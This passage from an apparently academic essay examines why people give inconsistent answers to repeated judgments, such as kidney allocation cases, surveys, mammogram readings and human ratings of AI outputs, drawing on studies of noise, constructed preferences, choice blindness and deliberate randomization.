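Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) argue in *Noise* that professionals often contradict themselves even in familiar work, which suggests that surveys aren't the only reason people look inconsistent. A doctor or judge may decide the same kind of case differently in the morning and the afternoon, or on Monday and Wednesday. Kahneman and his colleagues call this *occasion noise*, variation in one person's judgments caused by passing circumstances unrelated to the case. In one of the book's examples, a fingerprint analyst judges the same print differently at different times. Such noise is easy to overlook because, as Kahneman explained in UNSW's *Daniel Kahneman on 'noise'* (2021), people can find it only by comparing several judgments.

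Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, measured how often medical experts changed their diagnoses when they saw the same images again. They reanalyzed data from 102 radiologists who read up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, and from 13 physicians who read 300 images of the lower spine twice. The typical radiologist changed 21% of diagnoses and the typical physician 13%. These rates are close to those for moral dilemmas, although the gaps between readings were much longer than those between repeated dilemmas.

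Litvinova and colleagues explain the changes with a model in which an expert samples a few cues from an image and goes with the majority. If the expert samples five cues and 90% of those available suggest cancer, two readings of the image will conflict less than 2% of the time. If only 60% suggest cancer, the readings will conflict 43% of the time. Consistent with this model, experts most often contradicted themselves on the images that divided their colleagues, and they were less confident about those images from the start. Inconsistency also varied far more between images than between experts. In the kidney studies, too, most reversals occur in the cases that divide people.

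Follow-up examinations established whether each patient had the disease, so when a radiologist gave two different answers, one was definitely wrong. There is no such check for a moral choice like allocating a kidney. The only available standard is the woman's own values, which researchers have to infer from the same answers they are trying to evaluate.

### Is imprecision irrational?

An imprecise answer can be a mistake by the woman's own standards without making her irrational. More precision takes time, and on close calls it achieves little. Suppose her thresholds are ±10 and A's score is 1 point higher than B's. If she doubles the thresholds, she will pick A 88% of the time instead of 73%, but she will need about 305 steps instead of 92. If the scores are exactly equal, doubling the thresholds makes her take four times as long, and she is still equally likely to pick either patient. Someone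 with 60 cases to judge has good reason to stop early when the patients seem nearly equal, because picking the wrong one loses little by her own priorities.

That defense is weaker for a real transplant. A small difference in the woman's scores may decide whether a patient lives, and thinking for a few more minutes takes little effort. In WBUR's *cutting through the noise to explore human judgement* (2021), a radio interview, Kahneman defined noise as "unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical". A hospital has good reason to avoid it, since a patient's chances shouldn't depend on which day someone reads the file. The woman can't make her comparisons perfectly precise, but she could judge the case several times or ask someone else to judge it too. If she knew that her quick answers varied and still let one of them decide who got the kidney, it would be fair to criticize her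 for relying on it, even though the imprecision was not her fault.

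## Are the preferences not yet formed?

The mistake explanation works only if the woman already had settled priorities, because an answer can't misreport a preference that doesn't exist. But she may never have decided how to weigh a dependent against ten extra years of life. In that case neither answer was a mistake, because she had no preference between these patients until she was asked.

### Three versions of the account

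In the most radical version, she has no view on the question but answers anyway. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper about the human ratings that developers use to train AI systems.

A milder version is that she forms her preference while answering, which makes it a *constructed preference*. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options before they are asked. Some of his evidence came from gambles. Many people who choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one still put a higher price on the unlikely one, so their ranking depends on whether they are asked to choose or to set a price. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) added that people switch between methods of deciding, depending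 on how much effort a choice seems to deserve. On Monday the woman might weigh everything, find the patients equal and pick A because A has a dependent. On Thursday she might go by years of life gained and pick B. She would have read every fact correctly both times.

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott suggested a third version, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. On his view, people do have underlying preferences, but their first choices in an unfamiliar situation reflect them poorly. With practice, feedback and a reason to care about the outcome, their choices become consistent. The woman would be like someone who has to taste several wines before she knows which she likes.

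These versions predict different results if she sees the same pair ten times. If she has a non-attitude, her tenth answer is a coin toss, whatever she said before. For constructed preferences, *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) gives an example in which 80% of the considerations in a person's head favor one side and she answers from whichever one comes to mind. She will pick that side 80% of the time, on the tenth occasion as on the first, and any two of her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If she went by the majority of three considerations, two answers would match about 81% of the time. Only discovery predicts that her answers become more consistent with repetition.

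| If her preference is... | Tenth answer matches ninth | Tenth answer matches first |
|---|---|---|
| absent (non-attitude) | 50% | 50% |
| constructed afresh each time, from one consideration | 68% | 68% |
| discovered by the ninth answer, after a first guess | nearly 100% | 50% |

The table assumes that she doesn't remember her earlier answers. If she constructed a preference once and then recalled it, all ten answers would agree.

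### The dispute over unstable survey answers

Political scientists have argued about these possibilities since 1964, when Philip Converse examined a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed coins. Converse also noticed that people's first answers predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If opinions had been drifting, the second answers should have been better predictors because they were more recent.

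Converse concluded that a hard core of the public had firm opinions and never changed them, while everyone else answered more or less at random. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, this model fitted the answers almost perfectly. It fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. If the model held for a question on which 65% of people stayed on the same side, only 30% would have a real opinion. The other 70% would be answering at random, and half of those would match their earlier answer by chance.

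Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead attributed the inconsistency to vague survey questions and answer categories. A person with a fixed opinion may not know where it belongs on the scale. Achen's estimate of this vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study. His explanation also fits the pattern that had impressed Converse. If everyone has a fixed position and each answer adds a fresh error, the first answer will predict the third as well as the second answer does.

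Converse had anticipated this kind of objection. He picked out people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews, and found that their answers on that issue were much more stable than other people's. Everyone was asked the same questions, so the wording can't have been hopelessly vague. But people who follow an issue may be better at guessing what a vague question means, so Achen's explanation could still be partly right.

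Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, thought that most people hold conflicting considerations, meaning reasons for favoring one side or the other, and answer from whichever are on their minds. They rejected both of the usual explanations for inconsistent answers, that people's opinions are vague and that the questions are. One teacher they interviewed wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher plainly had opinions, and neither answer sounds like a misunderstanding of the question.

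Zaller and Feldman tested the idea by having interviewers ask several hundred people about three policies, twice, a month apart, and write down what came to people's minds. Among those asked to think aloud before answering, about two-thirds gave reasons on both sides over the two interviews. People with one-sided reasons gave more consistent answers. On whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, 88% of those whose reasons were all on one side gave the same answer twice, compared with 63% of those whose reasons were evenly split.

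The contrast was sharper, 91% against 50%, among people who explained themselves after answering, but that result is less convincing. Only seven people in that condition had evenly split reasons. People also tend to offer reasons for the answer they have just given, so someone who switches sides will naturally switch reasons too. The think-aloud results largely avoid this problem.

Conflict between the interviews predicted who would change their answer, as with the teacher, who sounded certain both times. Conflict within a single interview hardly predicted it. So asking the woman on Monday whether she feels torn might not reveal that she will answer differently on Thursday.

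In the latest paper in the dispute, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) reject all of these explanations as the main cause. They repeated questions within the same survey, with a few similar ones in between so that people wouldn't notice. Most of the questions asked people to choose between two political candidates, each described by a list of features, which is close to the format of the kidney cases. Across 53 surveys, 23% of people on average changed their answer within minutes.

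Jenke and King dispute Achen's explanation because they found that rewriting four standard questions to meet current good practice made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers. They also dispute Zaller and Feldman's, because showing people the same prompt before both presentations, to bring the same considerations to mind, didn't make their answers more consistent either. They attribute much of the variation to randomness built into human beings. In several of their experiments, they told people which candidate was probably better, and about half still didn't choose that candidate consistently. Those people had no preference left to form, although some may have been spreading their votes on purpose rather than choosing at random.

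Neither negative result is decisive. A shared prompt fixes one consideration but leaves the others free to vary, and Zaller and Feldman always held that chance partly determines which ones come to mind. The questions that were reworded may not have been very vague to begin with. Jenke and King themselves found that people gave less stable answers to complicated questions, and they recommend simpler ones.

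Another of their experiments fits the idea that considerations shift. They used webcams to track where people looked while comparing two candidates. The more a person's gaze path differed between the two presentations, the more likely they were to change their answer. Some of the difference in gaze came from the cameras, but Jenke and King estimate that at least 60% of it came from the people. This suggests that people can take in the same list of facts differently a few minutes apart, though it doesn't show that looking elsewhere caused them to change their answers.

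### What could be unformed in a kidney preference?

The kidney data are hard to reconcile with pure non-attitudes. Participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues almost never changed their answers to the easy cases, so they must have had some idea of which features counted in a patient's favor. But many of them may not have known how to weigh those features against each other, such as how many years of waiting one dependent is worth. Easy cases don't require this, because nearly every feature favors the same patient.

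Converse's two groups don't fit the contested cases well either. Response stability on those cases averaged about 87%. If every participant had either been perfectly stable or chosen at random, about a third must have chosen at random, since someone who does so on a case shown 20 times has a stability of about 59%. The standard deviation across participants would then have been about 19 percentage points, but it was about 14. Some participants must have been in between, leaning toward one patient without always choosing that patient.

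Vague wording is also unlikely to explain the inconsistent answers. The easy and contested cases used the same features and question, so any vagueness was present in both. Small differences in interpretation could still matter in a close call. If the woman took "one elderly dependent" to mean a frail parent on Monday and a healthy one on Thursday, that might change her answer.

The remaining explanation is that people construct their preferences when asked, though kidney cases leave less room for this than political questions do. The teacher had to recall reasons and could overlook schools altogether, whereas the woman has every feature in front of her, so only her attention to them and the weight she gives them can vary. Shifting weights would be a form of preference noise, and the kidney data are mild evidence against that.

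It may not be possible to tell from answers alone whether preferences are already formed. A woman with fixed priorities who compares patients imprecisely has a constant chance of picking A, and so does a woman who forms a judgment each time from a constant stock of considerations. Jenke and King point out that in surveys generally, lasting dispositions and evaluations formed when needed can produce exactly the same pattern of answers.

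### Ratings of AI outputs

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to sort inconsistent answers into types. They looked at *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. In PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments, some people scored the same chatbot reply more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points on a roughly 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points.

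They classed 57% of these cases as non-attitudes. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it's hard to think of a view about greetings that would explain that. Another 32% were constructed preferences. One person scored a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. Another 9% seemed to be measurement artifacts, such as confusion about the task. One person scored a reply that merely repeated the user's words at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The remaining 2% was a single case of a genuine but unsettled view, about a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

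These percentages describe only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The way Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the types is a more serious limitation. They coded the kind of content rated, whether the reply was clearly good or bad, whether reasonable standards for judging it conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They classed a case as a non-attitude if they couldn't imagine such a preference, and as constructed if they could see competing standards.

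| Content rated | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic (greetings, thanks) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Task-based (such as writing or code) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The strong link between content and type, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that their categories are meaningful, is partly a result of their classification rules. They say they considered content without letting it determine their decisions, but a greeting involves no competing standards and little to have a preference about, so under those rules an inconsistent rating of one was almost bound to count as a non-attitude. The size of the gap between scores barely distinguishes the two main types, averaging 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for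 constructed preferences. Someone who scores a greeting at 10 and then at 100 might also have been careless or have misread the scale.

Under the same rules, almost any reversal in a contested kidney case would count as a constructed preference, since the choice involves values and the features conflict. It would count even if the woman had firm priorities and had misread a number. The categories are useful for describing what might have gone wrong, but applying them this way can't show which explanation is true.

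### Stable answers without a prior preference

Stable answers alone are weak evidence that a person had a preference all along, because an arbitrary starting point can also produce them. Ghafouri and colleagues list several marks of a genuine preference, including stability over time and resistance to changes in wording.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used the term *coherent arbitrariness* for valuations that are sensible relative to each other but rest on an irrelevant number. They asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars and say whether they would buy various products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Yet nearly all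 the students, whatever their digits, would pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found much weaker effects in similar experiments, so the size of the effect is in doubt.

Something similar could happen with kidneys. Suppose the first case the woman sees draws her attention to dependents, and she decides on the spot that one dependent is worth six years of life. If she remembers this and applies it to every later case, she will treat two dependents as worth 12 years and never reverse an answer. If she had started with a different case, she might have settled on three years and been equally consistent. Either way, a researcher would conclude from her consistent answers that she had firm convictions.

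*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) shows that people can learn an arbitrary rule for moral choices and then follow it. In its experiment, 130 people repeatedly chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Pictures showed each group as human figures inside the dots on a die. Both groups always had the same number of people, but one die had more dots, with fewer people in each dot. Some participants learned from feedback that it was "correct" to save the group with fewer dots, and others learned the opposite. They kept applying their rule in 20 further choices without feedback. People don't have existing moral convictions about the number of dots on a die, so such convictions can't have made these later choices consistent.

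In a second experiment, participants tended to drop the learned rule when it conflicted with saving more people. The arbitrary rule guided them only where it didn't compete with something they already cared about. People may similarly lack an existing preference in contested kidney cases, since a person can care about both waiting time and dependents without having any view on how to trade one against the other. The comparison is inexact because participants in the kidney studies got no feedback on their choices, and those in the hostage experiment may have thought their task was to work out what the experimenters wanted.

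Researchers could test for coherent arbitrariness by randomly varying the first few kidney cases people see. If people's later priorities depended on those cases, the survey would have produced at least some of those priorities, however stable they were afterward.

### Do simpler decisions show preferences forming?

If people discover or settle their preferences through practice, their decisions should change over a study in a recognizable way. Keswani and colleagues found a possible sign of this. For each participant and session, they measured *model entropy*, which is how evenly the person's fitted decision model spreads importance over the patients' features. If *p*ₖ is feature *k*'s share of the total importance, model entropy is

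−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Model entropy is 0 when one feature decides everything and about 2.08 when all eight features in the study matter equally. It fell from session to session among participants whose answers to the repeated cases were more stable than the median. The trend was modest (correlations of −0.23 and −0.19 in the two groups), but it suggests that these people came to rely more on the features they considered most important.

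One explanation is that participants were working out what they cared about. Someone might begin by considering alcohol, obesity and working hours, then realize after 100 cases that only years of life gained and dependents matter to her. Her later answers would then better reflect her views. The other explanation is fatigue. By the fourth session she may be tired of reading eight features per patient and look at only two, in which case her earlier answers would be the better guide.

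These participants' consistency doesn't show whether they had formed a preference or were just saving effort, because a simple rule is easy to apply consistently in either case. The gaps of nearly two days between sessions help a little more, since ordinary tiredness should have worn off, though boredom with the whole study might not have. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why the models became simpler. Researchers could test this by bringing participants back after a month and paying them to consider each case carefully. Those who had formed a preference should still apply the same simple rule, while those who had only been saving effort should go back to using more features.

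A third possibility is that their priorities didn't change. Random errors make irrelevant features seem to matter a little, which raises the entropy of a model fitted to only 60 answers. If people made fewer errors as they got used to the task, their models would look simpler even if they gave every feature the same weight as before.

There is little other evidence that practice produces stability. Reversals on the sacrificial dilemmas were only slightly rarer by the third round. Plott's hypothesis may not predict a much larger drop, since practice helps mainly when people find out how their choices turned out. A shopper learns from buying a bad wine, but a participant who gives an imaginary kidney to patient A never finds out what happened to patient B. At most, she can notice that a rule she used in one case gives an answer she dislikes in another.

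Practice did not seem to settle the preferences of participants with below-median response stability. Their model entropy started high and stayed high, even though those who finished all five sessions had judged 300 cases. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants' preferences may still have been unformed at the end. They also suggest that some of them may have wanted to weigh many features anew in every case because of the stakes.

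## Does the variation come from careful deliberation?

The woman choosing between the two kidney patients may have thought hard on both days. On this account, she knows which facts about a patient matter to her but has no exact rule for trading one off against another. She weighs them afresh each time she sees a case, and small differences in what she notices, or in what she assumes about facts the case leaves out, shift her judgment slightly. The shift usually doesn't change her choice, but in a close case it determines which patient she picks.

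Such a woman has no complete ranking before the question comes up, so this account overlaps with the one about constructed preferences. But someone who constructs a preference may go by the first consideration that comes to mind, while a careful deliberator works through all the considerations she finds relevant. The account also differs from the one about response noise, because neither answer has to misrepresent her values. If someone read her reasons back to her on Friday, she might find both sets convincing.

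### Two defensible answers to one case

Patient B would gain 20 years of life from the kidney, compared with 10 for patient A, but A has waited five years and B only three. Both considerations are reasonable, since a kidney does more good when it adds more years of life, and a patient who has waited longer has been ill for longer and may be running out of time.

With the earlier weights (0.1 for each year gained, 0.6 for each dependent and 0.2 for each year of waiting), both patients score 2.6. Suppose that on Monday the woman dwells on how dangerous a long wait is and counts each year of waiting as 0.25. On Thursday she counts each year of waiting as 0.2 again, but she pictures what 20 more years would mean to B and counts each year gained as 0.11.

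| | Years gained | Dependents | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, patient A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.25 | **2.85** |
| Monday, patient B | 2.00 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Thursday, patient A | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| Thursday, patient B | 2.20 | 0 | 0.60 | **2.80** |

A change of a tenth in one weight is enough to give B the kidney. The same changes would not alter the choice in the earlier easy case, where A scored 5 and B scored 1. A leads by 4.35 points with Monday's weights and by 4.14 with Thursday's.

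Careful deliberation and imprecise comparison would therefore both produce steady answers to easy cases and reversals on close ones. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence about how people reach their answers.

### What people say while they decide

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 members of the American public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that sets rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewees discussed which patient features should count and then talked through three cases. Two of the cases came from the survey by Boerstler and colleagues, and many participants in that survey had changed their answers to them.

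One of these cases resembled the woman's. The first patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years, and the second had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve interviewees chose the first patient and eight the second. One who found the case very difficult chose the second because of the years gained. Another felt that "the positives and negatives cancel each other out here" and chose the first, who had waited longer. These were two different people, but one person could plausibly follow either line of thought on different days.

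The interviews also suggest how small differences in thinking could have large effects. Half of the interviewees treated some feature in a way that a weighted sum can't represent, often by using a threshold. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and four of them treated waiting time as important only within that range. The woman's patient A has waited exactly five years. If on Monday she thinks the danger starts at five years, and on Thursday she thinks it starts after five years, A loses the whole advantage from waiting.

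Some interviewees weighed a feature differently depending on the others. Two thought that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight than in the previous case because the patients were more similar in everything else.

While explaining their judgments, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then hesitated over a case because the ability to work might indicate a patient's quality of life after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said they might change them if they had more information.

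Others filled gaps in the facts with their own assumptions. One interviewee chose the patient with 10 years to gain after imagining that the dependent was a child, who would then lose a parent as a young adult rather than in childhood, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The argument would have failed if the interviewee had imagined a 25-year-old dependent. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who make different assumptions on different occasions may decide inconsistently for that reason alone.

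The interviews show how deliberation could produce reversals, though not that it does, because nobody judged the same case twice. They also encouraged deliberation, since the interviewers kept asking for reasons and an interview could last more than 45 minutes. In the larger kidney study, a session with 60 cases took about 22 minutes, or at most 22 seconds per case. That leaves time to compare several features but hardly to rethink whether working hours matter.

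Eight interviewees decided hard cases on a single prominent feature, often after discarding others, so harder cases did not always lead to more elaborate weighing. Four others gave each patient points and compared the totals, which is closer to weighing everything. Those who relied on one feature could still reverse themselves if a different feature seemed most important the next time.

### Do people who use more features reverse more often?

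If weighing many considerations makes answers vary, people who rely on more features should give less stable answers. Keswani and colleagues tested this in the larger kidney study. They used a regression to predict how stable each person's responses were on each repeated case. The predictors were how close the case was given the person's own priorities, how long the person took, and the person's model entropy, which is higher for people who rely on more features. They measured each feature's importance with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a model's predictions among its inputs.

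Besides the links with close cases and slow answers, they found that stability fell by 11.7 percentage points for each increase of 1 in model entropy. The table applies this to people who rely equally on different numbers of features.

| Features that matter equally | Model entropy | Expected stability, compared with using one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | — |
| 2 | 0.69 | 8 points lower |
| 4 | 1.39 | 16 points lower |
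| 8 | 2.08 | 24 points lower |

Response time had a smaller effect. The difference between a person's fastest and slowest times went with a drop of about 8 points.

These results fit the deliberation account, but high model entropy doesn't require complex reasoning, because random errors raise it too. If a participant tossed a coin for every case, no feature would be systematically favored, so importance would be spread fairly evenly across the features in her fitted model. Her model entropy would average about 1.8 if the chance errors for the eight features were independent, similar in size and bell-shaped. Someone who carefully weighed six features equally would have nearly the same entropy.

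The coin-tosser's answers are also unstable, so a few such participants could produce a link between entropy and instability even if nobody in the study deliberated. Including the closeness of each case in the same regression doesn't solve the problem, because random answers shrink the fitted weights and so distort that measure too.

Small fitted weights don't identify the people who toss a coin either. A woman whose priorities shift a little from case to case is also harder to predict than someone with fixed priorities, so a model fitted to her answers will have smaller weights.

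Some of the evidence counts against random answering. A participant who answers at random has no reason to take long, yet slower answers were associated with lower stability. Random answers would also rarely produce the stable models found for the 55 participants whose answers varied. These participants must have been using a fairly constant set of priorities, but they could have been applying it either carefully or just imprecisely.

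Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings of people with stable answers differed more from their fitted models, apparently because they said they cared about more features than their choices reflected. People with unstable answers also reported caring about many features, and their ratings were closer to their models. This closer match doesn't show that they weighed all those features, because a model fitted to random answers spreads importance widely and will roughly match anyone who claims to care about everything. The difference between the groups was also only borderline significant, and there was no clear difference when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

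Experiments offer a better test, because researchers can change how people decide and see whether consistency changes. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports five such experiments, in which people chose between pairs of products. Those who relied more on their emotional reactions chose more consistently. Careful thought may therefore add variation, at least in shopping. A similar experiment with kidney cases could ask half the participants to go with their first reaction and the other half to consider every feature, then repeat the cases a few days later.

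Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, looked instead for a pattern in the variation. They had students answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in one sitting, using a slider that made exact answers hard to repeat. If the variation came only from imprecise use of the slider, a single source of noise should have explained it. The data from 66 students fit two independent sources better, one for questions about harm and fairness and another for questions about loyalty, authority and purity.

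So a student who put slightly more emphasis on cruelty than in the previous round tended to put more on unfairness too. This pattern fits shifting priorities rather than slips of the hand. The shifts were small, however, and a passing mood could cause them as easily as careful thought. The questionnaire also asks mostly about general principles, so it doesn't show whether such shifts are large enough to change a decision about a particular patient.

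### Did people change their minds for good?

Deliberation can also have a lasting effect. If the woman thought about the patients on Wednesday and found a better argument for B, she should still favor B the following week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this with their third round of sacrificial dilemmas, which had a final sample of 241 people.

If people had reversed a judgment between the first and second rounds, the odds that they would reverse it again in the third were 4.94 times as high as for other judgments. People reversed about 12% of all judgments between the second and third rounds, so the chance of a reversal was very roughly 32% for judgments they had reversed before and 9% for the rest.

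People who had changed their minds for good should have reversed again no more often than anyone else.

Fresh weighing predicts something quite different. Suppose a person has a constant chance *p* of choosing A each time and her answers are independent. If she reverses between the first two rounds and again before the third, her answers are ABA or BAB. If she reverses once and then stays put, they are ABB or BAA. The chances are

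ABA or BAB: *p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*(1 − *p*)

ABB or BAA: *p*(1 − *p*)² + *p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)

If each person's answers are independent, half of the people who reverse once should reverse again, however strongly they lean toward one side. Imprecise comparison and coin-tossing also produce independent answers, so they predict the same 50%.

The figure of about a third lies between the predictions. The option to answer "Neither" explains some of the shortfall from 50%, because moving back to the midpoint did not count as reversing again. Memory may also explain some of it, if people repeated their answer from the week before. Even so, a minority of the changes may have lasted.

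Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked whether reflective people changed their judgments more often. They used short scales to measure participants' openness to opposing evidence and enjoyment of difficult thinking, and gave them puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

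Openness to evidence did not predict reversals. Reversals were slightly more common among people who enjoyed thinking and slightly less common among those who did well on the puzzles. The scale for enjoyment of thinking was unreliable, since its questions correlated poorly with one another.

These results are hard to use as evidence against the fresh-weighing account because it doesn't clearly predict whether reflective people will be more or less stable. A reflective person might vary more because she thinks of new considerations each time, or less because she remembers to consider everything on both occasions.

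Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with anyone between sessions, and whether this had changed their minds. Nearly half had thought about or discussed at least one dilemma, but only 16% of all participants reported a change of mind. This 16% accounted for about 19% of the reversals, so they reversed only slightly more often than everyone else. Even 19% is a generous estimate of the share of reversals that came from reasoned change, because it includes all of these people's reversals, not just those on the dilemmas they had reconsidered.

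This evidence also counts mainly against lasting changes, because the questions were about thinking outside the study. Someone who forgot the dilemmas as soon as she closed the survey, then weighed them carefully when she saw them again, would truthfully answer no.

### How far can people's stated reasons be trusted?

Asking someone for her reasons may not show whether she deliberated, because people can give sincere-sounding reasons for choices they never made. In *choice blindness* experiments, a researcher secretly swaps a person's choice for another, and many people don't object and go on to give reasons for the option they had rejected.

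Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral opinions. 160 volunteers recruited in a Swedish park rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. The questionnaire was on a clipboard with a hidden patch of glue. When a volunteer turned the page, a slip of paper bearing some of the statements stuck to the back of the board, exposing statements with the opposite meaning underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so a person who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

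The researchers then asked each volunteer to read out and explain three answers, two of which the researchers had altered. Sixty-nine percent of the volunteers accepted at least one altered answer. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of the volunteers had clearly argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with extreme opinions noticed the change more often, but even at the ends of the scale they missed about a third of the altered answers.

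An accepted swap differs from a reversal in the kidney cases because the volunteers did not choose the new answer themselves. But the experiment shows how easily people can defend either side. If the woman gives a thoughtful explanation for choosing A on Monday and another for choosing B on Thursday, the explanations don't prove that deliberation led her to either choice, because she may have come up with them afterward.

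Later studies confirm that people often fail to notice such swaps. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback about their own answers made Americans see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to rival candidates.

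People may notice some swaps that they don't report. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't report a change. In the two experiments in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 64 people chose between photographs or faces on a computer, which sometimes then showed them the picture they had rejected. Their pupils widened after a swap, a sign of surprise or arousal, whether or not they mentioned it. Some people later admitted noticing swaps they hadn't reported.

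Social pressure may explain part of this silence. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. When the experimenter seems competent, participants may assume that the mistake was their own or prefer not to make a fuss. Some of the volunteers in the park may also have noticed the change and gone along with it. If so, they were less confused about their own opinions than they seemed, but their explanations are even weaker evidence of how they reached their original answers.

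The kidney interviews are less prone to this problem, because nobody altered the interviewees' choices and many of them reasoned aloud before deciding. The interviewee who began to reconsider working hours was also not defending an earlier answer, since the new thought contradicted it. Still, a person can feel drawn to one patient first and look for reasons while speaking. Researchers could reduce that risk by asking people to list the considerations on both sides before they choose, then repeating the case a few days later. If careful weighing causes reversals, the second list should differ from the first in a way that favors the new choice.

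## Do people vary their answers on purpose?

The woman may have given the kidney to A on Monday and to B on Thursday because she wanted both patients to have a chance. A survey that asks for one name doesn't let her say so, but she can toss a coin in her head each time she sees the case. Her answers will then conflict half the time, even if she doesn't notice that she has seen the case before.

*Deliberate randomization* means intentionally choosing different options on different occasions. If the woman did this, neither answer was a slip and she didn't change her mind. Most of the evidence that people do this comes from experiments with money.

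### Choosing between lotteries three times

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between pairs of lotteries. Every lottery had four equally likely payouts, in tokens worth five cents each. On the hard questions, neither lottery was clearly better. In one, students chose between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a safer lottery that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. The easy questions had a clear favorite, such as 85 tokens for sure over a lottery that paid 12, 14, 16 or 96. A few questions had an outright wrong answer, such as taking 98 tokens for sure instead of 103.

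In the first part of the experiment, the students answered each question three times, with other questions in between and no warning that any would be repeated. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row and were told so in the instructions. Only one randomly selected answer from the two parts counted toward a student's payment, so students couldn't spread their risk across several lotteries.

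| Students who varied their answers | Far apart, unannounced | In a row, announced |
|---|---|---|
| On at least one question | 90% | 71% |
| On any particular hard question | 39–51% | 33–48% |
| On at least one easy question | 3% | 6% |
| On at least one question with a wrong answer | 6% | 0% |

These figures cover three answers, but a reversal is a difference between two. If three answers are not all the same, two of the three possible pairs conflict, so the reversal rate is two-thirds of each figure. For the hard questions, that is about 26% to 34% when repeats were far apart and 22% to 32% when they came in a row, similar to the higher rates for contested kidney cases.

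Once per question in the first part, the students could also pay one token to have a computer toss a coin between the lotteries. Twenty-nine percent of them did so at least once, mostly on hard questions.

At the end of the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the students why they had varied their answers when they knew a question was being repeated. Two coders agreed on how to classify the replies of 52 students who had varied. Of these, 41 (79%) said they had done it deliberately, six said they had changed their minds and one reported being indifferent. Nobody described it as a mistake. About 70% of the deliberate group mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try." However, the students gave these reasons afterward, and the choice blindness experiments show that people can readily justify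 choices they never made.

Smaller follow-up experiments used a single question, again with three announced repetitions. When Agranov and Ortoleva multiplied the stakes by ten, half of 26 students still varied their answers. The follow-up closest to a moral dilemma asked each of 57 students to divide money with two strangers. The student could give everyone $13, or take $17 and give one stranger $27 and the other $1. The second division has a larger total but is much less equal, and 42% of the students didn't choose the same division all three times.

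### What announcing the repetition rules out

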